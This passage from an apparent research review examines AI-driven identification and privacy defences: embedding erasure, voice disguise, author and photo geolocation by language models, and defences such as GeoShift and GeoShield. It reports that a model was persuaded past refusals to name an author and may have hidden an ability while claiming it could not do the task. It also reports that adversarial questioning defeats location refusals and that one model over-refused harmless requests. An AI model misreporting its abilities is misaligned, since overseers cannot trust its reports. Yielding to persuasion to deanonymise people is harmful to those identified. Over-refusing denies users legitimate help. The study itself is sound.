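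The recovery rates may also be weak evidence that the attack could recognise someone on another day. The dataset has no separate sessions, and the true gaze directions identified people slightly better than the model's estimates did. Half the people looked at no more than two zones, so the attack may mostly have learned where each person happened to look during the recording.

### When the task needs the information

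Completely removing a trait from a representation conflicts with any task whose answer is related to that trait. For embeddings, He and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the trait to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

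An ideal detector would give 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, whether or not the image shows a tube. Its average score would be 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. Linear erasure requires these averages to be equal, so any linear detector that still works must offset the 0.77 difference by scoring people with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube. Perfect removal, which would defeat every kind of attacker, leads to the same conflict. If an embedding is independent of the tube but still contains information about the diagnosis, anyone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from the embedding.

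In the experiment, LEACE lowered a linear detector's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the medical information was still there, but in a form that linear detectors couldn't use. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still distinguish patients with and without tubes, with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the erasure.

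An alternative from He and colleagues equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis. A recipient can still infer a tube from the diagnosis, which would be possible without the embedding, but the method tries to remove any other information about the tube. The linear detector then scored 0.865, while the informed attacker did about as well as before, at 0.767. The change therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy but gave no better protection. Another published method, which subtracts the average difference between the groups, raised a neural-network attacker's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with untouched embeddings.

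How much removing identity information harms a model's performance depends on how much of that information the task requires. A speech recogniser doesn't need most of the information about a speaker's voice, as ContentVec shows. But a model that monitors how one patient's brain changes over the years needs the stable anatomy that also identifies the patient.

### How to test a removal claim

A convincing test treats the finished system as a new encoder and audits it from the start:

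1. **Train a new attacker on the processed data.** An attacker trained only on the original data may fail just because the processed data look different. The test should use people whose data played no part in fitting the removal method.
2. **Try several kinds of attacker.** When Vimalkanth and Mitra tested the gaze differences from the middle row of the table above, a linear classifier identified 34.1% of samples, a small neural network 62.1% and a nearest-neighbour search 81.3%.
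3. **Test every layer and output that someone might obtain,** including logs and intermediate embeddings.
4. **Test linkage and attribute inference as well as naming.** If the task is related to a trait, measure how well an attacker can infer the trait among people with the same answer to the task.
5. **Give the attacker a realistic amount of data per person,** such as ten turns of conversation instead of one.
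6. **Measure lost usefulness on the same version, with the same settings.** Otherwise a developer could report the privacy of a strong setting and the quality of a weak one.

For voices, many evaluations report only the EER. Seo, Aulov and colleagues, most of them at the US standards agency NIST, criticised this practice in *Beyond EER* (September 2026). They tested five voice-disguising systems on more than 22,000 recordings each. In the table, the EER is for matching an original voice to its disguised version. The next column shows how often the right person was among the 20 closest matches, with two different voice encoders. Word errors are speech recognisers' mistakes on the disguised speech.

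| System | EER | Right person in top 20 | AUROC for sex | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 27.8% | 62–69% | 0.86 | 24% |
| RASP | 38.9% | 40–42% | 0.92 | 44% |
| Baseline | 39.6% | 23–26% | 0.57 | not reported |
| SHADOW | 45.4% | 14–17% | 0.96 | 37% |
| PHORTRESS | 49.8% | about 10% | 0.46 | 70% |

RASP and the baseline have nearly the same EER, but RASP's disguised voices almost always reveal the speaker's sex, while the baseline's hardly do. A search for the original speaker is also much more likely to succeed when the voice was disguised with RASP. SHADOW hides identity better than either, but it reveals sex almost as clearly as undisguised speech, for which the AUROC is 0.97. That may be acceptable to someone hiding from a search through a large collection of voices, but not to a woman who wants to be taken for a man.

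PHORTRESS is the most private system on every measure in the table, but also the hardest to understand, averaging about seven errors for every ten words. Its word error rate on English speech was 57% to 62% for native English speakers, 75% for native Hindi speakers and 82% for native Spanish speakers. Seo and colleagues do not give error rates for the original recordings, so some of this gap may come from the speech recognisers rather than the disguise.

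## Suppressing identification in deployed models and protecting what is shared

A developer can train a model to decline when someone asks who wrote a text or what place a photo shows, leaving identity information in the model instead of erasing it from the embeddings. People who share texts and photos cannot control which model a stranger uses on what they share, but they can alter it to make identification more likely to fail.

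### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, about a month after Piper's test of Opus 4.7. Several users who had succeeded with 4.7 tried to repeat their results with 4.8, and found that it more often refused to name authors and was less accurate when it did answer. On some attempts, 4.7 had correctly named one writer with a very small online presence, but 4.8 never did, even with prompts as close as possible to those that had worked on 4.7.

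A better-known writer had mixed results. Opus 4.8 guessed who had written one of this person's articles only after four rounds of persuasion, and its first twenty names were all wrong. Opus 4.7 answered the same request correctly without refusing. But Opus 4.8 had earlier named the same writer from 500 words of an unpublished post with the most obvious clues removed, so it could still identify at least some authors.

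These are small, informal tests, and the users did not report how many attempts they made. Opus 4.8 may have lost the ability or may have kept it but stopped showing it, or the results may reflect ordinary variation between attempts.

Variation alone could explain a run of failures. In the tests that Stevens described, even 4.7's success rate dropped to about 15% on one day. If 4.8's true rate were the same, ten attempts would all fail about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Text length matters too, since 4.7 named another writer from a long extract but not from much shorter ones. To rule out variation, a tester would give both models the same texts dozens of times, on the same days and at the same effort setting.

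If Claude Opus 4.8 had lost the ability, it would also do badly on tasks that give it little reason to refuse, such as deciding whether two unsigned texts have the same author. Any loss was probably not part of a general decline, since Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reported improvements across benchmarks. However, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that 4.8 did much worse than 4.7 on Vending Bench, a simulated vending-machine business.

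If the ability was only hidden, 4.8 should give the right name again when it has to choose from a list of similar writers, or after a little training on a different guessing task, much as matching squiggles improved face matching. One user noticed that Claude's reasoning sometimes came close to the author's line of work, which the text never mentioned, before Claude answered that it did not know. The ability could be hidden, but the model could also have narrowed down the candidates without being confident enough to name anyone.

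Anthropic could settle much of this by testing a version of the model from before its refusal training. It seems not to have said publicly whether it trained 4.8 to avoid naming authors. The model's own answers don't help settle the question. According to one user's paraphrase, 4.8 responded that it couldn't do the task at all and that reports of earlier models' success were due to gullibility or manipulation.

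Whatever the cause, the change gave anonymous writers little protection. People could still use 4.7, and less than four months later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which did well in Desai and colleagues' tests.

### Training audio models to ignore bystanders

An experiment with audio models shows more clearly how a model can keep an ability it no longer displays. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted assistants to answer questions about the person addressing them but not about people talking in the background. The questions in the experiment were about what bystanders said, not who they were, so the results are evidence about suppression in general rather than about recognising voices.

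The researchers made 3,768 training recordings, each mixing a main speaker with a quieter bystander, and wrote about 75,000 questions. Each question came with two alternative instructions, one to answer and the other to refuse if the question was about the bystander. They fine-tuned two open models on this data and tested them on 200 other recordings. In the forced-choice tests, the model had four options and could not answer "I don't know", so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

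| Questions about bystanders | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before | After | Step-Audio-2-mini, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore bystanders: refused open questions | 45% | 92% | 48% | 96% |
| Told to ignore bystanders: right when forced to choose | 61.5% | 55.4% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Not told to ignore them: right when forced to choose | 63.1% | 82.4% | 67.0% | 82.7% |

When the trained Qwen model had to pick an answer, it was still right more than twice as often as it would be by guessing, so its refusals alone make it look better protected than it is. Step-Audio was right only 28.0% of the time when told to ignore bystanders, which is close to guessing, but it could still understand them, since it was right 82.7% of the time without that instruction.

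Training made both models better at understanding bystanders, because it rewarded them for answering questions about bystanders under half of the instructions. The protection therefore depends on whoever writes the instructions. If a company left out the instruction to protect bystanders, the trained model would be a better eavesdropping tool than the original.

The training did little harm to the models' intended use. When "I don't know" was an option, Qwen's accuracy on questions about the main speaker fell from 95.5% to 92.7%, and Step-Audio's rose slightly. All the recordings had a single main speaker, and Zhan and colleagues warn that the trained models may fail on recordings with more than one.

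### How much of a location to reveal

A model asked where a photo was taken can give a partial answer, naming the country or city but not the street. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether the level of detail models reveal matches what people consider appropriate. They collected 1,200 photos with sensitive features such as visible people, protests or private spaces. For each photo, annotators decided whether a model should give the exact location, only the city or country, or neither. An exact answer would usually be appropriate for a famous landmark but not for a protest. Two annotators independently labelled 200 of the photos, and their labels agreed well.

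The test, called VLM-GeoPrivacy, covered 14 models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows how five of them answered a simple question about where the photo was taken.

| Model | Revealed too much | Revealed too little | Matched the annotators | Gave a location when annotators wanted none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
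| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% | 20.4% |

The best of the 14 models, o3, matched the annotators on just under half of the photos. Claude Sonnet 4 matched them almost as often but mostly made the opposite mistake, so the overall match rate doesn't show the difference that matters most for privacy. The results also imply that annotators wanted the exact location for about 39% of the photos, so a model that always gave it would match them only slightly less often than GPT-5 did.

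GPT-5 was better at judging how much detail was appropriate for a photo than at keeping to that level when it answered questions. When Yang and colleagues gave it a summary of the annotators' guidelines and asked how much detail was appropriate, it chose correctly for 64.7% of the photos. Showing it three similar photos with suitable answers also made it reveal too much 24.9% less often. These results suggest that better instructions could help, at least with users who are not trying to defeat them. Persistent or adversarial questioning can often get round a model's refusals, and it increased how often most of the tested models revealed too much.

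### A blanket rule or a judgement from context

GPTGeoChat (2024), the forerunner of VLM-GeoPrivacy, applied one limit to every photo instead of asking the model to judge each one. As Yang and colleagues describe it, an administrator sets how specific the model may be about location, for example country or city. They argue that this works for an organisation with clear privacy rules but not for a general chatbot, whose users upload all kinds of pictures.

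The main argument for judging by context is that a blanket rule blocks many harmless requests. It denies a useful answer to someone sorting old holiday photos or asking about a famous building, without protecting anyone's privacy. Claude Sonnet 4 did not refuse every request, but its caution had this effect for 39.2% of the photos.

The argument for a blanket rule is that the model often lacks the context that matters. People post pictures of London streets on a local forum and ask where they were taken, often without saying why they want to know. The same picture could come from a person trying to remember a walk or from a stalker. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) similarly points out that a model cannot verify a user's intent in searching for the people behind anonymous records. Wrongly giving a location is also harder to undo than wrongly refusing, because nobody can take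 back an address once a stalker has it. And a fixed rule is easier to test than a judgement that even the best model gets wrong half the time.

Refusals also make it harder for outsiders to find out what a model can do. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its own tests of the ability the model refuses to use.

The best rule may differ between abilities. Naming the author of an anonymous text has few everyday uses, so a blanket refusal inconveniences few users. A refusal may protect a dissident even if a determined official can get around it, because the official will have trouble checking whether the name the model gives is right. A guessed location is much easier to check against street imagery, so a weak refusal gives less protection. Since locating photos also has many more legitimate uses, a reasonable default would be to name the city or country and to give exact locations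 only for well-known public places.

### Changing the clues in a photo

People who post photos can't count on every model to follow such a rule. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed an attack and a defence. In the attack, called GeoTrace, a model lists the geographic clues in a photo and then narrows down the location in steps, using web search. They tested it on 525 outdoor photos from around the world and tried to leave out any that showed famous landmarks or directly indicated the place.

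With Gemini 3 Flash, GeoTrace placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 km, with a median error of 9.24 km. Its reasoning mentioned signs for 69.2% of the photos placed within 1 km, while climate and vegetation mattered more for rough guesses. The defence is a better test of which clues matter than the reasoning is, because it changes the clues.

The defence, GeoShift, is designed to mislead the model rather than remove the evidence it uses. A second model selects a false location with a similar climate and landscape and plans a few small edits that point there, such as new words on a sign. An image editor makes the changes, and the software may also add a faint watermark naming the false location.

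| Attacking model | Model that planned the defence | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No defence | 25.7% | 58.5% | 9 km |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL | 9.3% | 25.7% | 229 km |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 12.0% | 1,156 km |
| GPT-5 Mini | No defence | 17.0% | 48.4% | 29 km |
| GPT-5 Mini | Qwen3-VL | 5.5% | 18.1% | 523 km |
| GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 9.1% | 1,500 km |

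The protection does not seem to depend on planning the edits with the attacker's own model. When Gemini planned them, the share of photos located within 1 km fell by about 85% for both attacking models. Misleading clues also worked much better than simply removing the revealing details. When Shi and colleagues only removed details, GPT-5 Mini still placed 44.0% of the photos within 25 km, compared with 48.4% of the originals.

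An attacker who knows about the defence can do somewhat better. When GPT-5 Mini could name three possible places, at least one was within 25 km for 27.1% of the protected photos. This is an easier test than a single guess, and three guesses would probably have helped with the original photos too. In 65% of the protected photos that the attack still located precisely, the model detected the conflicting clues and disregarded the edits. The other 35% showed distinctive features that small edits could not disguise. Posting several photos of one place adds a further risk, because edits that point to different false locations could reveal the defence.

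GeoShift does little damage to the picture by the usual measures. With edits planned by Gemini, the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original and protected photos averaged 0.979, where 1 means identical. Edits planned by Qwen3-VL were cruder and averaged 0.885. These scores hardly measure whether the picture is still truthful. In one photo of a ship in San Diego, GeoShift changed the ship's name, replaced "California" with "Australia" and swapped the American flag for an Australian one. Many people would not want to post a photo altered in this way. The example also shows that the test set still contained some fairly direct clues. Both versions of the defence used one of Google's online image editors, so the owner had to upload the original photo to protect it.

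### Adding noise to a photo

Faint noise can also make a photo mislead a model without changing any sign in it. In *GeoShield*, Liu, Jia and colleagues added noise that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They used three versions of CLIP to compute noise that moves the photo's embedding away from geographic information while keeping it close to the embedding of a description that mentions no places. They tested the photos on four commercial models whose internal workings they could not access. The table gives results for 1,602 images from Google Street View.

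| Model | Within 25 km, original | Within 25 km, protected | Within 750 km, original | Within 750 km, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 2.9% | 73.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 3.6% | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 57.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 21.9% | 13.0% | 79.2% | 59.1% |

The noise cut accuracy at 25 km by more than four fifths for the first three models, but only by about two fifths for Gemini 2.5. At 1 km, accuracy fell from 7.3% to 1.1% with GPT-4o and from 8.7% to 4.7% with Gemini. Noise that works against several models therefore may not work against the next one. Shi and colleagues expect such noise to go out of date quickly, because it relies on different models reacting to the same tiny changes, whereas an altered street sign gives every model the same false evidence. The two defences were tested on different photos and against different attacks,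 so we can't tell from these figures which protects better.

Liu and colleagues estimated how much the protection reduced quality by having models describe each photo before and after protection and scoring how similar the wording was, with 1 meaning identical. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions scored 0.25 for GeoShield, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for three kinds of noise that gave much weaker protection. GPT-4o's descriptions scored 0.11 for GeoShield and 0.13 or 0.14 for the others, but these scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o probably words its descriptions differently each time, even for an unchanged photo. GeoShield's protection also still worked after JPEG compression and blurring, which matters because websites often compress uploaded photos.

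### Rewriting text

Writers can try to remove the habits and details that make a text recognisable. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, did this for the tweets of 250 people. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each person's tweets in formal prose and made personal details, cultural references and niche interests more general. Another model then checked for remaining clues, and Claude revised the texts that still had them. Slang and other informal language, which had appeared in 98.8% of the tweet collections, disappeared. Details of personal life were harder to remove, and the share of collections containing them fell from 81.6% to 48.4%.

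Arefin and Hammad measured what the rewriting had removed by testing how well a model could imitate each person. Claude paraphrased a new tweet to suit the user, guided by either the original or the rewritten collection. Two other models judged whether Claude's version or a human-written one suited the user better. They chose Claude's version 49.7% of the time when Claude had used the original tweets, but only 13.0% when it had used the rewritten ones. The judges also judged that 94.8% of the rewritten collections had kept their overall meaning, but they considered only the general context, so a text could pass even if it had lost details that mattered to its author.

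A text that is harder to imitate does not necessarily have an author who is harder to identify. The direct way to measure protection is to rewrite a text and then ask a different model who wrote it. When Desai and colleagues did this, rewriting hid who wrote private reviews much better than it hid who wrote research papers, probably because a paper's content often points to its authors.

Removing names and other details often doesn't prevent identification. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* describes how a model with web search could often find the published paper that a scientist was discussing in Anthropic's partly redacted interviews. The scientist's paper revealed some of the redacted information and sometimes narrowed the possible interviewees to one person. Removing the project descriptions would have protected the scientists better but made the interviews less useful to other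 researchers.
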